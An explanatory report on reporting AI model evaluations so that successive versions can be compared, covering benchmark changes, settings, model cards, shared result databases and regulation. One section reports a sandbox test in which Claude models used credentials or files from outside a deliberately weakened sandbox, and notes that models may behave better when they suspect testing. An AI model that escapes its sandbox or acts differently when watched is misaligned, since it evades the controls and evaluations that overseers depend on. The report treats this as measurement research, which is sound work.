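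Even when a new version is clearly better, the developer should report how many items each model got right that the other missed. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, which asks models to find 1,829 known software vulnerabilities again, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, a net gain of about 152 vulnerabilities. But Mythos missed about 190, and these percentages don't show whether Opus found all of those or none, which would matter to a security team deciding whether to run one model or both. The developer should also state whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Pogorelec gives it as 10.2%, which is relative to Opus's score, while the difference is 8.3 percentage points.

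### Continuing a series when the benchmark changes

Suppose a developer replaces an old test with a new one and gets these scores:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 70 | 62 |
| Version 2 | Not run | 66 |

If version 1's card gives 70 and version 2's card gives 66, the model appears to have lost 4 points. On the test that both versions took, it gained 4. The published pair combines the change in the model with the change in the test:

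66 − 70 = (66 − 62) + (62 − 70) = 4 − 8

Version 1 scores 8 points lower on the new test than on the old one, a drop larger than version 2's gain. A reader can see this only if the developer publishes version 1's score of 62 on the new test.

These scores support a claim about the new test only. On the old test, version 2 might score 74, or it might score 65 and be worse than version 1. Adding 8 points to every new score would not reliably continue the old series, because the new test may not be 8 points harder for every model. A change of MMLU harness, for example, lowered some models' scores and raised another's.

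The developer should instead end the old series with version 1's score of 70 and start a new one with its score of 62 on the new test. Version 3 will then need only the new test. If the old test still works, the developer can run version 2 on it to fill the empty cell in the table. If version 2 does worse than version 1 on the old test but better on the new one, users can check which test is more like their own work.

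When only part of a benchmark changes, a developer could report a separate score on the problems whose wording did not change and compare it with the old results on those problems. In CritPT-Corrected, for example, 40 of the 71 physics problems kept their original wording. With so few problems, the standard error of one score is about 8 points, so only a large change would be distinguishable from noise.

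### When the old settings hold the new version back

Keeping the settings fixed can put the new version at a disadvantage. If the old output limit was 16,000 tokens and the new version reasons at greater length, it may reach the limit on questions it could have solved. A prompt written for the old version can also work poorly with the new one, as happened with GPT-5 mini in the search-grading study.

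The developer can solve this by reporting two comparisons. The scores here are invented:

| | Old settings | Each version's best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 75 | 76 |
| Version 2 | 71 | 80 |

The first column shows what customers can expect if they switch models and change nothing else, and the second shows what they could get by adapting their prompts and settings. Publishing only the second column would mislead customers who switch without rewriting anything, and publishing only the first would put off customers who would gain from the upgrade.

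When comparing versions at their best settings, the developer should try equally many settings for each, or the new version may win only because more were tried for it. They should also choose the settings on practice questions that don't count towards the score. Otherwise, if ten settings are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

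Dhar and colleagues' short evaluation card has a similar pair of columns, one for a common setup with no solved examples in the prompt and one for alternative prompts. Their sample card for OLMo 2 lists ten benchmarks. None has a score in both columns, and six have no score in the common setup. They report difficulty gathering consistent details for their sample cards, so the format can't fix the problem unless developers run the extra tests.

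### Leaked and saturated tests

If a developer publishes the test questions with item-level results, later models may train on them. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing only an identifier for each item and whether each version answered it correctly. Outsiders can still count how many items the new version fixed or broke, but they can't check the questions for mistakes.

A developer can check for leaked answers by taking away the tools a task is supposed to need. With no tools and no reasoning, Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% of BrowseComp's questions correctly, which *Section 6* describes as a sign of limited contamination from training data. A developer should run this check on both versions, because the newer one has usually trained on more recent text and is more likely to have seen the answers.

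A model that can search the web may find the answers online during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist and published it in the appendix to its system card for version 5.1. The blocklist is part of the test setup, so a developer needs to use the same one for the old and new versions.

A saturated benchmark, on which the best models score close to the maximum, has little room to show improvement. On BrowseComp, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%, but Opus 4.6 used 4.9 times as many tokens per task. When a benchmark is saturated, the number of tokens per task can therefore be more informative than the score.

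A saturated test can still detect a decline. If version 1 scored 98% and version 2 scores 91%, something has probably broken. So a test that is easy to run is worth keeping for a few releases after it stops separating good models from better ones. But a high score on such a test may be weak evidence of risk. On a test of how well models run online influence campaigns, a copy of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored in the range linked to one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic reported the result but classed it as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

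Developers who drop a benchmark should explain why. OpenAI did so when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. The forum thread *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* quotes its recommendation to use another coding test, SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's June 2026 card included SWE-bench Verified, but its September card has no section on it, only one on SWE-bench Pro and two other variants. Saturation and leaked answers are good reasons to drop a benchmark, but unless the developer gives its reason, readers can't rule out that the score fell.

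The card that Dhar and colleagues propose asks developers to report whichever evaluations they have run. This keeps the work manageable for small teams, but it also lets developers drop a benchmark between versions without saying so. Listing the dropped tests would add only a line or two to the card.

### Naming the model and marking corrections

Tests before a release often use an earlier snapshot than the one customers receive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates its observations of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. It also says that the snapshot appears in another of its reports as "Model 3 Early", so readers can connect the two reports. To connect either report with the released model, readers would need Anthropic to say how the snapshot differs from the final version.

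A correction should include the old value, the new value and the place where the error appeared. Anthropic's changelog for the Fable 5 card does this for the Vending-Bench setting. Its changelog for the Mythos Preview card is less consistent. Anthropic explains that it removed a quotation from one section because the words came from Claude Opus 4.6, but lists "two model name typos" without saying which models or where. A wrong model name beside a score could seriously mislead someone comparing versions.

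According to the same changelog, Anthropic renamed its internal variant of ECI, a public capability index, to distinguish the two. The variant had also been called ECI, so a reader might have plotted Anthropic's internal figures on the public index. The September card uses the heading "AECI", presumably the new name.

In Batzner and colleagues' shared database, nobody can edit a record once the project has accepted it. Contributors correct errors by adding an explicit correction or retraction. Each run also has its own identifier, so the database can keep both scores when two runs of one model conflict. Developers could do the same with their own cards. For example, Mythos Preview's BrowseComp score was 87.9% in the June card but 86.9% in the April card, according to the unofficial summary. Readers who find both figures need to know whether the second came from a correction, a new run or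 a different setup.

### A model card entry before and after repair

The entry below uses the scores from the changed-benchmark example. SupportQA is an invented test of customer-support questions, and the other details are invented too. Before repair, the entry for version 2 reads:

> SupportQA: 66.0 (version 1: 70.0)

After repair, it reads:

> SupportQA 2.0: 500 questions, percentage answered correctly, higher is better
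>
> - Scores: version 2, 66.0%; version 1, 62.0%
> - Difference: +4.0 points (95% interval +1.3 to +6.7); 35 items fixed, 15 broken
> - Models: version 2 at commit 8c1f2e7; version 1 at commit 3ab94d0
> - Setup for both: harness commit 51d07aa, prompt file support-v3, no solved examples, temperature 0, output limit 4,096 tokens, no tools, one attempt
> - Best settings: version 2, 68.4%; version 1, 63.2%; best of five prompts for each, chosen on 200 separate questions
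> - Item-level results: supportqa-2.0-results.csv
> - Change of test: version 1 scored 70.0% on SupportQA 1.0, and version 2 has no score on that test. Scores on the two tests are not comparable.
> - Dropped: FAQ-Match, because version 1 scored 99.2% and the test no longer separates models
> - Correction, 5 December 2026: output limit corrected from "2,048" to "4,096"; scores unchanged

Most of these details are already in the harness's settings file, so the developer can copy them. The remaining work is to run version 1 on the new test and choose the best settings. If the developer has time to add only one number, it should be version 1's 62.0%, because without it the model appears to have gotten worse. The count of 15 broken items is the next most useful, because customers can see from it that the upgrade made some results worse even though the average rose.

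### The sandbox test for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 follows part of this procedure by reporting older models' results on a safety test beside the new model's. The test places a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and networks the model can reach. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

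The test is apparently Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a post on Anthropic's safeguards blog, describes how the test gives the model a routine task and puts something that would help just outside the sandbox. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release, so it probably used much the same method for all three. But the scenarios, instructions and reasoning effort may still have differed, and the three percentages can't show whether they did.

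The instructions could make a big difference. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A reduction of that size would take Mythos 5's 39% below 2% without any change to the weights. If Mythos 5.2 had received clearer rules than Mythos 5, the drop would mostly reflect the rules. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a reader should check this first, before crediting the drop to the model.

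The developer also needs to label precisely what each rate measures. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave far less often. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is probably a rate of misbehaviour, since it is far below a fifth. Someone who called both figures the "escape rate" could conclude that Mythos 5.2 was many times safer than other recent models, or that Anthropic had contradicted itself.

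If the setup was the same, chance can't plausibly explain the drop from 39%. Even with only 100 scenarios per model, the gap between 39% and 3.1% would be about seven standard errors. An unpaired comparison would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one between 3.1% and 3.3%, so Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are best treated as tied on this test.

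These figures also omit Mythos 5.1, the release between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so they don't show which release brought the improvement. Even with identical settings, models may respond differently to being tested. Pogorelec reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. If such suspicion makes a model behave better, some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

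### What version numbers can tell users

Many developers of ordinary software use semantic versioning, a rule for choosing version numbers. A number such as 2.4.1 has three parts: major for changes that may break other people's programs, minor for new features that shouldn't break them, and patch for bug fixes. Other developers can then install patches automatically and test major updates first.

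Ajibode and colleagues want model developers to move towards this system. They found 148 different naming practices on Hugging Face. A scheme for models might look like this:

| Part of the number | In software | Possible meaning for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Breaks the documented interface | New input or output format, or a shorter maximum input |
| Minor | Adds a feature without breaking anything | New weights with the same interface |
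| Patch | Fixes a bug | New documentation or packaging, with the same answers |

The major and patch rows work fairly well, because a developer can check whether the input format or the weights have changed. The minor row is a problem because a minor update is supposed to preserve everything that worked before, and new weights rarely do. Qwen3, for instance, got more than a quarter of the MMLU-Pro questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong, even though its average score rose. If one newly wrong answer counts as a breaking change, almost every retrained model needs a new major version number, and the number no longer separates small changes from large ones.

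Software can avoid this because its documentation defines what each function should do. If a function that adds two numbers returns the wrong sum, everyone agrees that it has a bug. Nobody has written down the right answer to every question a language model might receive, so customers come to depend on behaviour that the developer never promised. When GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code in June 2023, OpenAI could have considered the change a patch, but it was a breaking change for anyone whose program ran the answers directly.

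Dhar and colleagues ask developers to update their evaluation card with each major version or significant round of further training, but a developer who wanted to skip the tests could call the release minor. A safer rule is to run the tests whenever the weights change and, for a served model, whenever the company changes the system prompt, filters or anything else that affects its answers.

Developers can still use a version number to warn customers that their software may stop running. To see how the model's answers changed, customers need to know how many test items the new version fixed and how many it broke. They shouldn't let new weights install automatically, even if the version number changes only slightly.

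## Can shared formats, platforms and rules make the records complete?

Shared formats can now record almost everything a reader needs to compare two versions of a model, but they require little of it. Hugging Face accepts a result with no metric, settings or model revision. European law requires some developers to document their metrics, but not to use the same metrics for the next version.

### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

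Every Eval Ever, the shared database behind the Evaluation Cards audit, stores each evaluation run as one file. Batzner and colleagues divide the format into five blocks:

| Block | Contents | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who reported the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether they ran the test or copied the score from a document | Yes |
| Model | Its name and developer, and the service or local software that ran it | Yes, except the service or software |
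| Settings | Temperature, output limit, stop sequences, tools and so on | No |
| Results | Benchmark, source of the questions, metric details, score and uncertainty | Yes, except the uncertainty and the metric's standard identifier |
| Item-level data | Prompt, model's answer, correct answer and score for each question | No |

Contributors also have to name the harness and give the date the record was created, but the test date is optional.

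The results block includes a field called `lower_is_better`, which records whether a lower score is better. Software can then classify a fall from 0.31 to 0.25 as an improvement on a toxicity measure, where lower is better, and as a decline on a coding test, where higher is better. Other fields give the type of score and its range. For ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high", the contributor enters 1, 2 or 3 and lists what each number means.

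The format leaves unknown settings blank, but some of the project's own conversion software fills in other missing values. When the converter for LM Evaluation Harness logs finds no numeric score for an item, it records a score of 0 and marks the answer wrong. If version 1 got that item right and version 2's log lacks the score, anyone counting negative flips would wrongly count one. Similarly, when the converter for HELM logs can't find when a test took place, it records the time of the conversion. Leaving the value blank would be safer in both cases.

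The item-level file can include a hash of each prompt and its correct answer. Anyone with the files for two versions can use the hashes to match the questions exactly, then count how many the new version newly gets right or wrong. The format identifies models less precisely. An API model's name may include a date, as in `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, but Hugging Face models are conventionally named by developer and model, without the commit, so a record wouldn't show which revision of a repository was tested unless the contributor added the commit under "additional details". The main fields also don't link a model to its predecessor.

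Batzner and colleagues propose correction rules under which the old record and the new one link to each other. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a short reason, so that earlier analyses can still be repeated. If a model's developer complains that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the score as disputed and invite the developer to submit another. They would keep both scores without ruling on which is correct. These rules are untested, because nobody had disputed a record when the researchers wrote them.

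Batzner and colleagues required little information in each record so that the database could include already published results. If someone submits a third MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without knowing which harness produced it, the software gives a warning but accepts the record. Researchers who need to know the harness can filter out such records.

### Hugging Face's results files

Hugging Face launched a feature called Community Evals on 4 February 2026. In its launch post, *Community Evals* (2026), the company complained that model cards, papers and evaluation platforms reported different scores for the same models. Under the new system, a benchmark's repository defines the test and displays a leaderboard, while a model's repository holds its scores in small files. The site shows these scores on the model's page and collects them for the leaderboard.

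A complete entry can be as short as this one from the Hugging Face documentation, for a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA:

```yaml
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
  value: 0.412
```

The dataset, the task and the value were the only required fields in March 2026, and that was still the case in early December. The other fields are optional:

| Optional field | What it adds |
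|---|---|
| Dataset revision | The exact state of the benchmark's repository |
| Date | When the test took place (if blank, the site uses the date of the commit) |
| Source | A link to logs, a paper or another site |
| Verification token | Proof that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service |
| Notes | Free text, such as "no-tools" |

The format has no field for the metric, and even the scale can be unclear. The 0.412 in the GPQA example is presumably a fraction, or 41.2%. Hugging Face's longer example, for Humanity's Last Exam, has a value of 20.90, which must be a percentage. If a file for a very hard test contained the value 0.9, a reader couldn't tell from it whether the model had scored 0.9% or 90%.

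The benchmark's repository is supposed to supply the missing information, because reported results have to match the task defined there. But Hugging Face requires a benchmark to specify how it scores answers only if it uses Inspect AI, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Hugging Face's minimal example for another benchmark, a mathematics competition, gives just a name, a description, a task and the framework. To find the metric, a reader has to look up how that framework works. The task definition can also change, and an entry without the dataset revision doesn't show which definition applied.

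The dataset revision identifies the questions, but no field identifies the model's revision. Suppose a developer tests a model on 30 May, uploads retrained weights on 1 June and adds the results file on 3 June with the date left blank. The site dates the score 3 June, so it appears to belong to the new weights. If the developer fills in the date, readers can use the commit history to find which weights were in the repository on 30 May, but they can't tell whether the developer tested those or a private copy. Writing the model's commit in the notes would solve the problem.

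Developers who put each version in its own repository avoid most of this confusion. If versions 1 and 2 have separate results files that list the same task and dataset revision, readers know that both scores refer to the same questions, although the prompts, reasoning effort and number of attempts may still differ.

Programs that read the leaderboards automatically start with even less information. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists nine fields for each entry, including the rank, the value, any notes and the path to the results file. It lists no field for the date, the dataset revision, the metric or the model's revision, but a program can use the path to look up whatever the submitter recorded in the results file.

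### Badges, and who can remove a score

A score can have up to four badges. "Leaderboard" and "source" are links. "Community" means someone submitted the score through a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) that the model's author hasn't yet accepted. "Verified" means the test ran on Hugging Face's service with Inspect AI. That makes the result easier to audit, but the badge doesn't show that someone independent of the developer ran the test.

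Anyone can submit a score for any model, and the score appears on the model's page without waiting for the author's approval. In principle, this lets outsiders fill gaps. If a developer never tested version 1 on the benchmark used for version 2, someone else can run both versions on it and add the scores.

A model's author can remove such a score by closing the pull request. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that authors can also hide results associated with their models. Authors need some protection against mistaken or malicious scores, but they can also remove or hide accurate ones. If an outsider found that version 2 scored 5 points lower than version 1, the author could remove that result from the page.

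By December, Hugging Face had documented a similar power for benchmark maintainers, who can hide a model from their leaderboard, for example because they dispute its results. The remaining models move up, and the hidden model's page stops showing its results on that benchmark. Hiding version 1 of a model would therefore remove one of the two scores readers need to compare it with version 2. The approach to disputes that Batzner and colleagues propose is better for tracking versions, because readers can still see the disputed score and the objection to it.

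People can also use the two systems together. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group that runs Every Eval Ever, has written software that turns Every Eval Ever records into Hugging Face results files. According to *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the software copies the dataset, task, score and date, and adds a link to the full record, where readers can find whatever settings the contributor recorded. The software covers four benchmarks so far.

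Before submitting anything, the software checks whether the model's page already has a score for the same dataset and task, and reports a conflict if the scores differ. It has no model revision to compare, so it would report the same conflict whether one score was wrong or the developer had retrained the model in between.

### What reporting standards ask about earlier versions

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, includes a criterion that developers name the exact model version they tested. This helps readers match a result to a model, but a developer can meet the criterion without reporting a score for any earlier version.

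Dhar and colleagues want updates to show users what has got worse, but the evaluation card they propose has no column for the previous version's score. A user would have to find the old card, and could compare the scores only if both cards listed the same benchmarks and metrics.

The US standards agency NIST has come closer to addressing the problem, though only in a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March.

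Nine countries and the European Union have since built on that draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This July guidance, which still linked to NIST's initial draft, tells outside evaluators to design tests that allow meaningful comparison "across models, versions, or time points". It treats two parts of the setup differently:

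- Evaluators should always keep the grading the same, including the scoring criteria and the grader.
- Whether they should also keep the prompts and settings the same depends on the purpose. A test of what a model can do at its best may need a different prompt for each model.

The guidance also asks evaluators who adjust their method during testing to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Such a record for a new version of a model would let readers separate the effect of the setup from that of the model. But the guidance doesn't require anyone to test an older version. It also leaves agent tests and the interpretation of results to other documents, so it covers only some of the scores in a modern system card.

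A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers documentation rather than testing. It proposes templates for describing datasets and models, which NIST hopes will become an international standard. The templates' requirements bind only developers who choose to claim that their documents conform. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the filters that a company runs around it. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature. A company could therefore change its filters, and with them the answers customers receive, without changing the model as the draft defines it.

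### What European law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to write technical documentation that includes the testing process and evaluation results, and to keep it up to date. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list for this information doesn't mention evaluation scores.

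The Act requires documentation for the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to also describe the evaluation strategy in detail, including the criteria, metrics and results. Most open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both documentation duties, so these rules do little to improve the records of the small developers who publish most of the models on Hugging Face.

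The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, and it includes a standard documentation form. Companies that sign its transparency chapter commit to updating the documentation when relevant information changes, including for updated versions of the same model. They also commit to keeping previous versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. The Code encourages them to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

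Keeping old documents prevents a company from quietly replacing the record of version 1 with that of version 2. But it doesn't make the two records comparable, because the company can still change the test between versions.

The Code's safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, has a stricter rule for evaluations. Evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Reproducibility means that someone could repeat the test of version 2 and get a similar result. That person could also run version 1 on the same test if that version is still available, but the rule doesn't require the provider to do this.

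So neither the Act nor the Code requires a provider to use comparable metrics across versions. The AI Office has the power to request more information and evaluate models itself, so it could obtain a missing comparison, but customers and outside researchers have no such powers.

Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a disclosure rule with incomplete or selectively positive information. A rule that requires "results" without specifying which ones makes this easy, because a provider could omit every benchmark on which the new version did worse and still comply.

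### Do reminders make developers document more?

Software could prompt developers to fill in the gaps while they work. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) presents DocML, a tool that adds a panel for this to JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write and run code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, with a short explanation and an example for each, and links them to the relevant code. When the user exports the card, DocML lists any sections that are still empty.

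The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had experience sharing models, randomly assigning eight to use the tool and eight to work without it. Everyone received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, then another 20 to build a new model from different features of the same data and update the card again.

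| Result | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added ethical considerations | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted contradictions fixed | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The difference in ethical considerations is weak evidence that DocML helped. If the tool had no effect and three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would land in the same group 20% of the time. A technical fault also kept one of the three from getting access to DocML until the end of the second task.

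The DocML tool didn't help people find the errors, and it may have drawn attention away from evaluation. The group without it mostly added material about metrics, test data and how they had evaluated the model, while the group with it wrote more about training and context. DocML did help people keep the notebook and the model card consistent. In the first task, six of the eight people without the tool corrected the card but left the old text in the notebook, while only two of the eight with it did so.

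Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't properly test reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. They also looked at which sections people wrote, not whether anyone kept the first model's score beside the second's. When a developer exports a card with a new score, a tool designed for comparing versions could look for the old version's score on the same test and show a warning if it's missing.

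### Strict forms or partial records?

The argument for accepting partial records is strongest for results that already exist. Few of the results in the Evaluation Cards audit included the temperature, so a database that required it would have excluded almost all of them. Many of those gaps are permanent, because nobody recorded the setting or the developer has retired the model. An incomplete score may be the only remaining evidence of how an earlier version of a model performed.

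A blank can also be useful if readers can see it. In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition explains that its Evaluation Cards site never estimates missing values and displays undisclosed fields alongside the others. Readers can then see if a developer leaves the prompt out of every card.

Demanding forms often go unused. When Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub for models with explicit model cards, they found only 24, although the proposal was already well known. The form's length may not be the reason. Google's Model Card Toolkit, which takes statistics directly from a developer's code, also had hardly any users on GitHub. The researchers suspect that the toolkit automated the easy sections and left developers to write the hard ones.

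A platform that accepts partial records gives developers little reason to complete them. On Hugging Face, a score with three fields can appear on the same leaderboard as one with full logs. Some of the producers that Ajibode and colleagues surveyed often lacked a clear standard for what to include. A short list of required fields would give them one, and would give busy developers a reason to spend an extra ten minutes completing the record.

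People can still enter useless or wrong values in required fields. Every Eval Ever requires contributors to describe the harness, and at least one record lists the harness version as "unknown". A developer who had to enter a temperature before publishing might guess, and a wrong setting is worse than a missing one because readers have no reason to doubt it. For new tests, the harness already has the temperature, the prompt and its own version number when it runs, so a platform could require those fields without asking anyone to type them.

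The two sides are partly arguing about different records. An archive of old results should accept whatever people have. Developers who newly claim that version 2 is better than version 1 can meet a higher standard, because they still have both models and choose whether to make the claim. Hugging Face could add a badge for comparisons that include both models' commits, the dataset revision, the metric, the settings and both scores. Entries without the badge would remain on the site.

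A badge wouldn't affect developers who prefer not to publish a comparison, and those whose scores fell have the most reason not to. The EU could add a line to its documentation form where large providers give the previous version's score on the same test, or the reason there isn't one. A law that fixed the metrics permanently would be worse, because it would have kept companies reporting flawed benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. Requiring an overlap of one release would let developers replace a bad benchmark, as long as they first ran the old model version on the new benchmark.
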